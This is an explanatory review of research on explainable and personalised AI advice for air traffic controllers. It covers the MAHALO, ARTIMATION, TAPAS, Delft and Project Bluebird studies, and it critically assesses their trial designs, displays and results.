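An invented example shows how an explanation can lower agreement with advice without doing harm. A controller usually keeps crossing aircraft about 9 miles apart, well above the required 5. The program advises a 15-degree turn to the right. If she sees only the line showing the turn, it looks reasonable and she accepts it. If she also reads that the advice aims for a separation of 6.6 miles, she realises this is less than she likes and adds another 6 degrees to the turn.

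She now agrees with the program less because she understands it better. A colleague who usually aims at 7 miles reads the same text, finds that it suits him, and presses "execute". If their responses are averaged, the explanation might seem to have had no effect.

To look for this pattern, Westin and colleagues divided the controllers at each site into two equal groups based on the distance each had usually kept in the first session, one group closer to the target of the optimised advice and one farther from it. The clearest result came from the second Italian scenario, where the target was 7.7 miles. With the fullest display, controllers whose preference was within 1 mile of the target changed the distance by a median of 0 miles, while those whose preference was farther away changed it by a median of 2.57 miles.

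That is a large difference for two groups of nine, but it's one of many the researchers examined. Seven measures, three displays and two scenarios at each site gave 84 possible comparisons, and about four would be expected to fall below the 5% level by chance alone. The paper reports 11, and in ten of them the controllers who preferred similar spacing responded more favourably. That consistency makes the pattern more believable than any single figure does, although the measures overlap, since someone who agrees with a proposal will usually also leave it alone.

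It is less certain that the text caused the difference. The gap between the groups was in the same direction with the line and the diagram, but was not significant. A significant gap only with the text doesn't establish that the displays had different effects. The researchers would have had to test whether the gap was larger with the text, but they report only comparisons within each display. Some gap is also unsurprising with any display, because a controller who likes 7.7 miles has no reason to change a solution that gives her 7.7 miles.

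### Should an explanation raise agreement?

The team first assumed that transparency leads to understanding, and understanding to acceptance. They dropped this assumption partly because of a thought experiment, described in the CORDIS summary, in which the program gives poor advice. A good explanation should then make the controller less willing to accept it. An explanation should therefore help her decide whether the advice suits the situation, which may raise or lower agreement.

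The argument is sound, but it doesn't depend on the trials' results. The trials provide little evidence about whether explanations improve decisions, because the researchers did not deliberately include faulty advice or score the controllers' changes as better or worse. A controller who widens the separation from 6.6 miles to 9 gains a margin in case the pilot turns late, but the aircraft flies a longer detour, so neither choice is an error. An experiment that tested the claim would need some advice that sent an aircraft towards a third one, just as the diversion experiment needed an airport that was filling up.

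MAHALO also tested a more modest explanation than its researchers had in mind. The project's concept paper, *Building transparent and personalized AI support in air traffic control* (Westin, Hilburn and colleagues, 2020), suggests that a program that knows a controller's preferences could tell her why it proposes something else and why that is better. For the controller in the example, this might read: "6.6 miles instead of your usual 9, because the wider turn would delay a climb you have already cleared." The text in the trials gave the 6.6 miles but did not compare it with her usual 9.

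### Does personalisation help?

Westin and colleagues' second conclusion is that the study "has demonstrated that personalization helps" to make advice more acceptable and easier to work with. Their results don't support such a strong claim. None of the four scenarios showed significantly higher agreement among controllers with the personal advice than with both other kinds. Personal advice tied for the highest agreement in Sweden, where the optimised advice came late and with wide margins. In one Italian scenario, it got less agreement than an optimised solution that came early with a modest turn.

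The trials did not test personalisation fairly, because each personal model was based on only six solutions, so whether personalisation helps is still an open question. The results do support the narrower claim that controllers tend to respond better to advice that keeps aircraft about as far apart as they would themselves. A designer could apply this without modelling a controller's whole style, by letting each controller set a preferred distance and optimising the rest. The researchers name this distance as the most promising setting to explore.

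The advice was also limited to solving each conflict with one turn by one aircraft. Some controllers prefer to turn both slightly, as four of the 14 in the earlier Swedish study did, and no amount of data could have matched the advice to their way of working. According to the CORDIS summary, such advice may steer controllers towards one kind of solution, and comparing it with their own plan gives them an additional task. Pilots similarly objected to having to check a recommendation.

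The team's later guidelines go further than the data. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* that the results suggest highly personalised advice with little transparency brings the greatest benefit: "as long as the system is doing the right thing, transparency is not required." In their scheme, however, "the right thing" is whatever the controller would have done. If she has overlooked a third aircraft, a program that copies her may overlook it too, and the familiar advice will give her less reason to check.

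The controllers seem to have been more cautious. CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems* reports that they were open to using the program but less keen to base decisions on its output without inspecting it first.

Elsewhere in the guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues say more carefully that a program should do more than imitate people. It should look for the best and safest solution where there is one, take account of the controller's preferences where several solutions are about equally good, and give reasons when it departs from those preferences. They also want to let controllers choose how much information to see, because someone short of time may need only the intended distance. This advice seems sensible, though it is based more on the researchers' judgement and the controllers' comments than on the measurements.

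### Compromise solutions and the need for data

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (August 2025) reviews 16 papers and concludes that personalisation tends to raise acceptance. Its evidence includes the result from the Swedish trainees, which it acknowledges was not significant, and it describes the MAHALO results as inconsistent across scenarios.

The survey describes a 2024 experiment by Guleria, Pham and Alam that is more useful for a designer. It compared advice that matched the controller, advice that minimised travel time, and a compromise between the two. To find the compromise, the program scores each candidate solution for efficiency and for similarity to the controller's habits, then takes a weighted sum of the two scores. Suppose that, for the controller who likes 9 miles, the efficient 6.6-mile solution scores 1.0 for efficiency and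 0.4 for similarity, her own solution scores 0.6 and 1.0, and a turn that gives 8 miles scores 0.85 and 0.8. With equal weights, the 8-mile turn has the highest total, at 0.825, compared with 0.80 for her own solution and 0.70 for the efficient one. Controllers in the experiment liked the matching advice best, with the compromise close behind and the purely efficient advice last.

Another study in the survey gives an idea of how much data a working personal model requires. The researchers recorded more than 570 conflicts from two controllers, compared with 36 per person in MAHALO, and the resulting models could predict only heading changes. The more experienced controller was very consistent and accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The less experienced one was more flexible and sometimes adopted the colleague's solution, judging it more efficient. This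 is only a hint from two people, but personalisation may matter most to experienced controllers, whose habits may also be the easiest to learn.

*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* also warns that a program designed for high acceptance may become too persuasive, and notes that air traffic control researchers have paid little attention to this risk. The Delft researchers had already suggested in 2015 that a program could begin by matching the controller's own solutions and gradually move towards better ones as she came to trust it. That could help her improve, but the program would be using trust built on familiar advice to win acceptance for unfamiliar advice. She would need to know when its advice began to depart from her habits.

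The solution space diagram may change what controllers do. *How Do Visualization Choices Affect Human Decision-Making?* (Lyu, Borst and colleagues, 2025) compared it with another display of the same conflicts, the Highly Interactive Problem Solver. People rated the diagram more favourably, but their actions varied more when they used it. With the other display they responded faster, gave fewer commands and left smaller safety margins, particularly in light traffic. The distance a controller prefers may therefore depend partly on the display, so a program trained on her preferences with one display might need retraining for another.

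## Showing controllers the solutions the computer rejected

In the MAHALO trials, the advice was always a single turn by one aircraft. A program that searches for such a solution usually examines and discards many others. ARTIMATION, another European research project, used discarded solutions to build explanations. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes the program and a trial with 21 experts and students.

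### How the search works

ARTIMATION's program is a genetic algorithm, which starts with a collection of candidate solutions and improves it over many rounds. Each candidate is a complete set of trajectories for the aircraft involved, some altered and some not. Every round has three steps:

1. The algorithm scores each candidate on how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are, and how many changes of direction they contain. Each change of direction is an instruction that the controller has to give.
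2. It selects candidates to build on. Most are the best ones, but it keeps some weaker ones so that the search doesn't settle too early on one kind of solution.
3. It makes new candidates from these. Crossover combines paths from two candidates, and mutation changes a single candidate at random, for instance by making an aircraft turn a little later.

In an invented example, aircraft A conflicts with B, and B also conflicts with C. Each detour takes two turns, one to leave the original path and one to return.

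| Candidate | Time in conflict | Extra distance | Changes of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A makes a detour | 40 seconds | 3 miles | 2 |
| 2: C makes a detour | 50 seconds | 2 miles | 2 |
| 3: A and C make detours | 0 | 5 miles | 4 |
| 4: B makes a detour | 0 | 6 miles | 2 |

Crossover produces candidate 3 by taking A's path from the first candidate and C's from the second. Candidate 4 is a mutation of the original plan. Both remove the conflicts, but candidate 3 adds less distance and candidate 4 needs fewer instructions, so which one ranks higher depends on how the algorithm weights distance against the number of instructions. The algorithm doesn't try every combination, so it may miss a better solution.

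### An answer, a heat map and a storyboard

The researchers built three displays from the search. The simplest, which they call the black box, shows only the chosen solution. It draws the new paths, places the controller's instructions along them in order, and gives the smallest distance that will remain between the aircraft.

The heat map adds the other paths that the algorithm explored. The program blurs each path slightly and adds up the results, so that safe paths merge into green areas and conflicting ones into red areas. In one published example, the controller can see that one aircraft may continue or turn left, while two others must turn left. The point where green changes to red along an aircraft's path also shows her roughly how long she can wait.

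This information comes from the search, but the map leaves some of it out. Each candidate is a set of paths that is safe or unsafe as a whole, and a map that adds up paths can't show which ones belong together. Suppose two aircraft are flying head-on. They will pass safely if both turn right or both turn left, but if one turns right and the other left, they move to the same side and stay in conflict. Either turn can therefore be safe for each aircraft, depending on what the other one does. An area without colour is also ambiguous, because the algorithm may not have tried it.

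The storyboard explains the solution as a series of pictures, one for each step. It also shows a less efficient alternative that would work, and a "limit solution", which is what the controller would have to do if she didn't act right away.

### All 11 experts preferred the answer alone

The paper's description of the trial lists 11 experts and 10 students, which fits the results, but the abstract reverses these numbers. Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who worked in research or training. The students were about to leave for their first posts at a control centre.

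For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic and then studied one of the displays for up to a minute. They then drew the solution they would use and filled in a questionnaire. Everyone used all three displays, in varying order, on both easy and difficult conflicts.

In the interviews afterwards, all 11 experts said they preferred the answer alone, although one also liked the idea of the heat map. Eleven people are few, but if only three in four such experts shared this preference, a unanimous result would occur only about 4% of the time. The students were more divided:

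| Display | Experts' understanding (out of 5) | Students' understanding (out of 5) | Students' choice for future use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 4.0 | 4.4 | 6 of 10 |
| Heat map | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3 of 10 |
| Storyboard | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1 of 10 |

The understanding scores are participants' own ratings of how well they understood where the solution came from. Both groups gave their highest average to the answer alone, which didn't explain this. Across all participants, the answer alone scored significantly higher than the storyboard for understanding and than both explanations for acceptability. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays, although students trusted the advice more than experts did. While user testing was still under way, CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI* had credited the prototype with increasing users' understanding.

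Hurter and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity and interpreted one pattern as a sign of instinctive acceptance. By this measure, experts tended to favour the storyboard and students the heat map, but none of the differences was statistically significant, so they do little to counter what the experts said.

### Time, clutter and losing the picture

The experts mainly preferred the answer alone because it let them decide faster. It also resembled the tools they already knew and didn't hide other information on the radar screen. Participants warned that the heat map could cover important traffic, and that a controller absorbed in the storyboard might stop watching the rest of her sector. One expert was reluctant to accept any solution that wasn't his own, because he might not be able to recover quickly if something went wrong.

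Students who liked the heat map found it attractive and appreciated that it didn't push them towards a single solution. They could look for their own path and allow for something the program had left out, such as turbulence. They acknowledged that this took longer when a conflict was complex. Most participants thought they didn't need the computer's help with only two aircraft. They wanted help with three or more, but that was when the explanations were hardest to read.

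Despite its name, the "black box" display shows where each aircraft will turn and how much separation will remain, which is much of what the controller needs to check the solution. The experts rejected two ways of visualizing the computer's search, but not information about the solution's consequences.

Experienced controllers weren't sure which criteria the algorithm used, and answering that question would have needed a different explanation. They said they sometimes make small changes to several aircraft so that no single flight has to take a long detour, whereas the algorithm tended to change fewer aircraft. In the invented example, one of these controllers might choose candidate 3 and wonder why the program proposed candidate 4. A short, faithful explanation would be "two instructions instead of four, for one extra mile". The trial didn't test this kind of explanation, so its results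 don't rule out that experts would find reasons useful.

### What the trial could not test

Hurter and colleagues don't describe giving participants deliberately faulty advice, so their trial, like MAHALO's, can't show which display best helps people notice a poor solution. Participants also rated their own performance, and the paper doesn't report whether the solutions they drew were good.

The interviews suggest that the advice influenced participants. Several, mostly students, said that they doubted their own solution when the computer proposed a different one. This doubt is useful if the computer's solution is better, but harmful if it is worse.

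Researchers could easily run the missing test with a genetic algorithm, because it scores and discards many poor solutions. They could present one of these as the recommendation, such as one that leaves too little separation or sends an aircraft on a needless detour. If participants drew a solution before and after seeing it, researchers could measure how often each display led someone to abandon a better plan.

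The paper's conclusions are more optimistic than these results. It concludes that explanations make decisions more efficient when there is less time pressure, and increase confidence and competence in training, but the trial tested neither claim. Elsewhere, the paper more cautiously recommends giving no explanations for decisions under time pressure, and using them in training or to investigate unexpected behaviour afterwards.

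### TAPAS asks when to explain

TAPAS, a European project led from Spain, compared a task with plenty of time and one with very little. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) reports tests of one program for planning traffic flows the day before and another for resolving conflicts on the day itself.

The first program looks for hotspots, sectors where planned traffic exceeds capacity by more than 10%. It simulates a day in ten-minute steps. At each step, a neural network chooses how much to add to each flight's ground delay, up to ten minutes, until the hotspots disappear or the flight reaches its maximum delay. To explain these choices, the researchers trained a decision tree, a branching set of simple rules, to imitate the network. The tree lists reasons for a flight's delay and reasons for choosing a different delay.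 These reasons are faithful only as far as the tree captures how the network decides.

The traffic planners generally found the explanations appropriate, but sometimes hard to access and far too detailed. They didn't need a record of every calculation step in their daily work, though they thought it could help in training or when authorities certify the program. They wanted to know what a plan would do to each sector, how many flights it would affect and how much delay it would save. They also wanted assurance that the program didn't favour particular airlines or countries.

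A planner working a day ahead has time to read, so time pressure alone can't explain this preference. The planners compared the program with CASA, the EUROCONTROL algorithm that already assigns delays to flights when traffic exceeds capacity. They can't see how CASA reaches its results, but they trust it because it solves the problem. Valle and colleagues conclude that trust comes mainly from seeing a program work well over time, and that a serious failure can quickly destroy it.

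This is a reasonable account of how trust develops, but a program's good record is a better guide in routine cases than on an unusual day, when the program may face conditions it has never encountered.

### One solution first, others on request

For conflict resolution, TAPAS gave controllers facts about the conflict instead of explaining the program's reasoning. A table showed which aircraft were involved, when the conflict would begin and how close they would come. Below it, the program ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to resolve the conflict. The researchers first put the table on a separate screen and later moved it to the radar screen so controllers didn't have to look away from the traffic.

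The controllers said this was enough. They preferred to see one solution by default and look up others if they wished. They also wanted to know when the aircraft should return to its planned route, since resolving a conflict doesn't complete the job. They often objected to solutions for practical reasons. For example, they said the program should not send an aircraft above the altitude it can reach, and should preferably choose a descent for one that already plans to descend.

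Controllers tended to accept solutions they disagreed with if those solutions removed the conflict. This flexibility may be sensible, because many different solutions can be safe. But it could become overreliance if a solution removes one conflict and creates another a few minutes later.

TAPAS did test what happened when the automation failed. In some runs, the program was supposed to resolve conflicts while the controller monitored it, but it malfunctioned. The controllers noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts. Valle and colleagues expected this because the participants were well-trained controllers, but didn't report how many took part. Unresolved conflicts are also easier to notice than plausible but poor solutions. The controllers worried that years of monitoring would erode the skills they would need to take over.

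### Making the search visible

The explanations in ARTIMATION and in TAPAS's flow planning came after the computer had found its solution. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have instead studied programs whose search people can follow directly. In *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, Zou and Borst (2025) use the search tree, the branching set of partial routes that many planning programs build as they look for a way around obstacles.

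They reveal the search in six levels, each of which adds to the one before:

- the final route
- the region where the program may search
- the grid or scattered points that divide up this region
- the points that the program has explored
- the search tree that connects them
- an animation of the tree as it grows

Once the explored points are visible, a user can click on one to see the route through it and how much longer it would be.

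Forty university staff and students, none of them experts in such programs, answered eight questions about how a program worked. They answered the same questions at five levels of detail, starting with the second. The share of correct answers rose from 32% to 54% among the half who studied a program that searches a grid, and from 47% to 63% among the half who studied one that samples points at random. Random guessing would give about 31%, so even the fullest display left many people with an incomplete understanding. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since everyone moved from less detail to more and no group stayed at one level.

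Participants' confidence rose from about 58 to 74 out of 100, and it rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. Some of the detail was misleading. The grid program examines single points, but the display coloured the whole square around each one, so several people concluded that the program had examined an area and changed correct answers to incorrect ones. The ARTIMATION heat map could mislead people in a similar way because it turns separate paths into coloured areas.

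Such displays also take computing time. On one set of maps, saving the complete tree at every step added almost 69 times the original running time of A*, the search method that NASA's emergency planner used. Recording only the changes and drawing the tree afterwards added at most about 25% on average. Zou and Borst recommend showing less detail when time is short. They suggest that an operator who learned in training how the program works could understand the final tree at a glance.

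### Searching in terms controllers know

*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) describes an air traffic control program designed around factors controllers already consider. Starting from an aircraft's position, the program marks the places the aircraft could fly to next without turning too sharply, turning again too soon or arriving too late. It then calculates conflict zones, the areas where flying straight ahead would bring the aircraft within 5 miles of another.

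The program treats these zones as walls that block the view. An aircraft cannot fly straight to a place hidden behind a wall, so the program rules that place out for the next leg. A* then selects the most promising remaining place, and the program repeats the process from there until it reaches the point where the aircraft should leave the sector.

A controller who asks "Why not turn here?" can see the red zone that blocks the turn and which aircraft causes it. This explanation is faithful because the program used the same zone to rule out the turn. Unlike TAPAS, it doesn't need a second model to imitate the first.

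In simulations with up to 20 aircraft at one altitude above the Netherlands, the program found a conflict-free path for 98.5% of the aircraft, in about 4 milliseconds on average. That is fast enough for a controller to test her own ideas without noticing a delay. A version that calculates exact distances instead of zones found a path for 99.7%, in about 13 milliseconds.

The program can also weigh delay against separation. Each path gets a score, and the lowest one wins:

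score = w × (delay ÷ maximum delay) + (1 − w) × (required separation ÷ actual separation)

Here w is the weight given to delay, between 0 and 1. Suppose the maximum delay is 300 seconds and the required separation is 5 miles. One path adds 10 seconds and leaves 5.5 miles between the aircraft, while another adds 60 seconds and leaves 9 miles. If both goals count equally, the scores are 0.47 and 0.38, so the wider path has the better (lower) score. If delay has a weight of 0.8, the scores are 0.21 and 0.27, and the quicker path is better. The two tie at a weight of about 0.68, which the program could give as a counterfactual explanation. A controller who prefers the 9-mile separation could set the weight herself. But so far this scoring works only in the version that calculates exact distances, which doesn't produce conflict zones to show her.

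The simulations also leave out much of a controller's work. Aircraft keep a constant speed and altitude, and the program treats the other aircraft's paths as known. Its search may miss a workable path, so "no solution found" doesn't mean none exists. Zou and colleagues did not test whether controllers understand this program better than other programs, and they call for experiments to find out. In 2024, the control centre in Maastricht introduced a display related to the solution space diagram, so there is some practical precedent.

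### Explain in training, keep it short on duty?

All three research groups broadly advise explaining the program fully in training and showing less during live work. ARTIMATION and TAPAS also suggest that fuller explanations suit planning. The case for showing less is strongest in conflict resolution, where experts had little time to study the displays and saw little need for them. In training, an instructor can stop the traffic, compare several solutions and correct misunderstandings. Participants in ARTIMATION thought trainees could start with the fuller displays and move to simpler ones as they learned how the program behaves.

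The evidence is less favourable for planning. The planners in TAPAS had time for explanations but mostly asked for the effects of a plan. They did value tracing a total, such as the delay in one sector, to the individual flights behind it. A planning tool could therefore show the effects first and keep the detailed reasons one click away.

Training can teach a controller that the program ranks solutions with fewer instructions higher, or that it assumes constant speed, but she needs information about the current case to know that it hasn't accounted for today's storm. That information can be brief. The remaining separation, the latest time to act and a note of what the program hasn't checked would all fit beside a recommendation.

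None of these studies tested the proposal itself. To test it, researchers could train one group of controllers with full explanations and another with only the answers, then give both the same short display during simulated duty. The extra training would be worthwhile if the first group rejected more of the faulty solutions without rejecting more of the sound ones. Researchers would also need to check whether the first group accepted more of the faulty solutions. In Delft, more detail made people more confident even when they were wrong, and participants in ARTIMATION warned that controllers who had come to trust a tool might stop checking it.

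Two controllers in ARTIMATION warned that trainees who use such a tool too early in training might copy its strategy before developing their own. Instructors could avoid this by having trainees solve each conflict before seeing the computer's solution. The trial used the opposite order.

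## Project Bluebird's agents for controlling a sector

ARTIMATION's program and the MAHALO advice dealt with one conflict at a time. Project Bluebird is developing programs, which it calls agents, to direct all the traffic in a sector, the block of airspace one controller is responsible for. The project is a British research partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs most of the UK's air traffic control. An agent issues clearances, which are instructions such as "climb to 34,000 feet" or "turn left 20 degrees".

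NATS's *Project Bluebird* says the purpose is to help and potentially advise controllers. Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that the team first wants to see how well an agent can control traffic by itself, and will then turn to nearer-term uses such as decision support. Even those uses would be new, since controllers' present tools point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do, according to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

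### A copy of the airspace over London

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes BluebirdDT, the simulator in which the agents work. The simulator covers the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A researcher chooses a sector for the agent to control, and the simulator replays the real traffic around it. Once an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the simulator has to calculate its path, because the agent may give different instructions from the ones the aircraft received on the day.

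A controller doesn't know an aircraft's weight, how fast it will climb or the exact wind, so the simulator withholds this information from the agents too. They receive a wind forecast, but the wind that moves the aircraft can differ from it. Climb rates and speeds vary as they do in recorded flights, and simulated pilots can respond late. A program that treated a forecast as fact, like the one that sent pilots between two storms near San Antonio, would perform poorly in this simulator.

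Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) list the evidence needed to show that the simulator is realistic enough in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, but don't yet claim to have all of it. They also want each agent to explain its plans, partly to meet European guidance on AI. The agent should draw its planned path, mark the aircraft that influenced its decision, and fill in flight strips, the slips on which controllers note instructions. They suggest counterfactual explanations, such as "A would not have been turned if B had been 1,000 feet higher". They see no use in showing a controller every branch of an agent's decision tree while traffic is moving.

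### Hawk and Falcon

Hawk follows rules that the researchers drew from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training material. One set keeps aircraft apart, and the other shortens their routes and reduces the time they spend below cruising altitude. Hawk chooses only the next clearance, so it has no plan beyond that to display. An observer can only judge whether the clearances issued so far form a longer plan.

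Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector as a series of points, each with an altitude. It searches for efficient plans that keep aircraft apart and deliver each one to the next sector as agreed, using much the same method as ARTIMATION's genetic algorithm.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) explain how Falcon decides which aircraft to plan together. When aircraft A enters the sector, Falcon looks for A's most efficient path and finds the aircraft in its way. It then finds the aircraft in the way of those aircraft, and optimises the plans of the whole group. If A's path conflicts with B, and C is in B's way, Falcon includes C in the calculation even if C never comes near A.

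On the screen, both agents circle the aircraft that limit what the selected aircraft can safely do. Falcon also draws the plans of all the aircraft it has optimised together. A scrolling list shows recent clearances.

The circles show the controller which aircraft the agent took into account, but not how much each one mattered. With Falcon, a controller may also have to work out the chain that connects A to a distant C.

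### One conflict, step by step

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) presents Mallard, a third agent at an earlier stage of development. It is designed for a future airspace in which aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided lanes. There is a lane 3.5 nautical miles to each side of a route's centreline, so the two lanes are 7 miles apart. The navigation standard keeps aircraft within 1 mile of their lane, so aircraft in opposite lanes stay at least the required 5 miles apart. Mallard only has to choose a lane, an altitude and sometimes a speed, rather than choose among dozens of headings.

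Every few seconds, Mallard checks its plans by simulating up to an hour of traffic. The simulation includes changes in the wind, slow responses from pilots, and 15 minutes without radio contact. If two aircraft come too close in any of these cases, Mallard classifies the conflict by the angle at which they meet, their relative speed, and whether they are level, climbing or descending. It then tries the strategies for that class in order, from a ranked list that the researchers drew up with expert advice.

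Suppose that A and B are flying towards each other along the same centreline at 34,000 feet, and would meet in 12 minutes. Mallard might proceed as follows:

1. **It tries the top strategy.** Each aircraft moves to the lane on its own right. Mallard changes only the part of each plan that led to the conflict, leaves later steps such as the descent alone, and simulates the whole sector again. A and B now pass safely, but A catches up with C, a slower aircraft already in that lane.
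2. **It tries to repair the result.** Mallard keeps the lane change for now and treats A and C as a new conflict with a list of its own. It can't move A back to the left until A has passed B, because it may not reverse a change that is still needed. Suppose that slowing A down brings it too close to D behind it, that other aircraft occupy the altitudes above and below, and that no further change solves these problems.
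3. **It goes back.** Mallard undoes the lane change and tries the next strategy for A and B, in which B descends to 33,000 feet. The simulation finds no conflict, even with a different wind or a lost radio link, and Mallard accepts the plan.

Mallard can combine up to three such changes. If a conflict remains after the third, it undoes the latest change and tries the next strategy in its place. If every combination fails, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a human controller. Kent and colleagues count this fallback as a failure in their tests.

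Mallard ties its clearances to events instead of clock times. For example, an aircraft that has changed lanes might return to its route once the other aircraft has passed. If a headwind delays that by two minutes, the instruction still comes at the right moment.

### The strategies Mallard never tried

Mallard keeps a record that links each conflict to its class, the strategy chosen and the resulting change of plan. A controller can replay this record step by step to see that B has to descend because of the conflict with A, and that the two aircraft didn't change lanes because of the conflict with C. These explanations are faithful because the search itself produced them.

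She can't learn from the record why B descended instead of A climbing. Mallard stops at the first plan that works, so it never tested the climb. A note such as "not tried" beside the remaining strategies would keep her from assuming that Mallard had rejected them.

Stopping early can also produce a clumsy plan. If slowing A down had solved the problem with C, Mallard would have accepted two lane changes and a speed restriction, even though a single descent would have been enough. Kent and colleagues say the search tends to find simple solutions first but isn't guaranteed to find the simplest one.

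Kent and colleagues propose showing the full record in training and when reviewing an exercise. On duty, controllers would see the planned paths, the points where clearances are due and any suggested solution, and could ask for the rest. Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of both displays but haven't evaluated them with controllers. The ARTIMATION and TAPAS researchers recommended much the same division, which is also untested.

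There is also little evidence about how well Mallard controls traffic. British controllers and instructors who went through example conflicts found Mallard's logic broadly familiar, and it has resolved conflicts in a few simple training scenarios. In widespread bad weather, when aircraft have to leave the lanes, a human or a different program would have to take over.

### Controllers think aloud

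Procter and colleagues provide some evidence of what controllers make of the Hawk and Falcon displays. They had controllers think aloud while watching the two agents run a simulated sector. The researchers call their findings preliminary and don't report how many controllers took part. The controllers only watched the agents, so they had no traffic of their own to handle and no recommendations to accept or reject.

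The circles helped the controllers find Hawk's mistakes. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". If the faster aircraft started 10 nautical miles behind, it would need 25 minutes to close to the 5-mile minimum, and at airliner speeds it would fly well over 150 miles in that time. The circle let the controllers see that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft catching up with one another, when otherwise they might have seen only an unnecessary instruction.

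In the diversion experiment, pilots could see which criteria the assistant used, but most of those who received recommendations didn't notice that the criteria left out traffic. The controllers had an easier task because deciding which aircraft are relevant to one another is a large part of their job, so they could compare the agent's selection with their own very quickly. However, the study had no comparison group without circles, and its published examples don't include a case where the agent failed to mark a relevant aircraft, which would be the more dangerous error.

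The display was less helpful when Hawk didn't give an instruction. Hawk kept one aircraft on an assigned heading, and the controllers thought the aircraft could have resumed its own navigation. They said they didn't understand why Hawk hadn't let it. Circles and a list of past clearances don't readily explain why an instruction is missing, and Hawk had no longer-term plan that might have shown when the instruction would come.

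Falcon does have such plans, and the controllers saw their benefit. But they found Hawk easier to follow, because Falcon also showed its plans for the other aircraft. One said of Falcon's display, "it is a lot to interpret". ARTIMATION's participants had also said that explanations were hardest to read when several aircraft were involved. Falcon's designers could show only the selected aircraft's plan at first and add the others on request, but that might hide the reason for a detour if the reason lies in another aircraft's plan.

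Seeing how an agent worked didn't make the controllers trust it. They often judged its controlling to be below professional standards, and the displays made this easier to see. After an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft, one controller described a growing "amount of negativity towards it". If the agent really was controlling poorly, this reaction suggests that the display was useful, even though it would count as a failure in a trial that measured success by trust.

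In interviews for the same project, controllers connected trust with experience. Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) quotes one who remembered that everyone was nervous when automatic conflict alerts were introduced. They soon gained confidence as they saw that the alerts were nearly always right and learned the few situations in which they weren't. Another controller was open to an agent's suggestions "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea".

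### Taking the trainees' exam

The controllers in the think-aloud study judged the agents by the standards of their profession. Carvell and colleagues turned such standards into a formal test. New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. The researchers adapted this course for agents over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, and called it Machine Basic Training.

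Trainees are graded in six areas. The researchers assess agents in four of them: safety, planning, coordination (delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed) and controlling (the technique used in giving instructions). They left out radio communication, which the simulator handles, and human factors such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. Agents can practise on the ordinary exercises but, like trainees, do not see the exam exercises beforehand.

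In the exam, an instructor watches an agent control traffic in three 30-minute exercises, writes a report on each run, and grades every area on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then uses all three reports to decide whether the agent is satisfactory in each area. To pass, the agent must be satisfactory in every area.

The researchers also checked whether instructors could grade agents consistently. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement about the ranking was 0.64, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). That is well above chance, but the instructors still differed in their judgements. They were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring people.

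Hawk and Falcon first took the exam in January 2025. Hawk took it again in August, after the researchers had revised its rules. The table shows in which areas the assessor found each agent satisfactory:

| Agent and exam | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hawk, January | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

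The researchers learned from the written reports what to fix. In January, three of the aircraft Hawk controlled failed to reach the altitude agreed with the next sector, and its plans often seemed short-term. The researchers changed the rules so that Hawk would detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left the sector at the agreed altitude. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, so the August run may have used traffic on which the researchers had already received comments. New exercises would test the improvement more strictly.

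Falcon did well at coordination because its optimisation treats the agreed exit as a requirement. It scored lower than Hawk on controlling in January because it tends to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that trainees learn. This part of the exam rewards familiar methods, which is reasonable for decision support because a controller can check a familiar manoeuvre faster than an unusual one. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean that Falcon's path was bad.

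In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the industry association CANSO, NATS researcher Richard Cannon says that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blames a lack of processing power, not the agent's method.

### Kept apart, but not safely

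Neither agent passed in safety, although the assessors' comments record no loss of separation. Besides keeping aircraft apart, trainees have to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that remain safe if the wind changes, a pilot responds late or no further instruction gets through.

Suppose aircraft A has to climb through aircraft B's altitude, and the agent predicts that they will be 7 miles apart at that moment. If A is heavy and climbs slowly, it may reach B's altitude later, when they are only 4 miles apart. A careful controller would stop A's climb 1,000 feet below B until they have passed each other, or put both on headings that keep them apart before A climbs. If an agent clears A to climb without either precaution, the two aircraft will usually still stay far enough apart.

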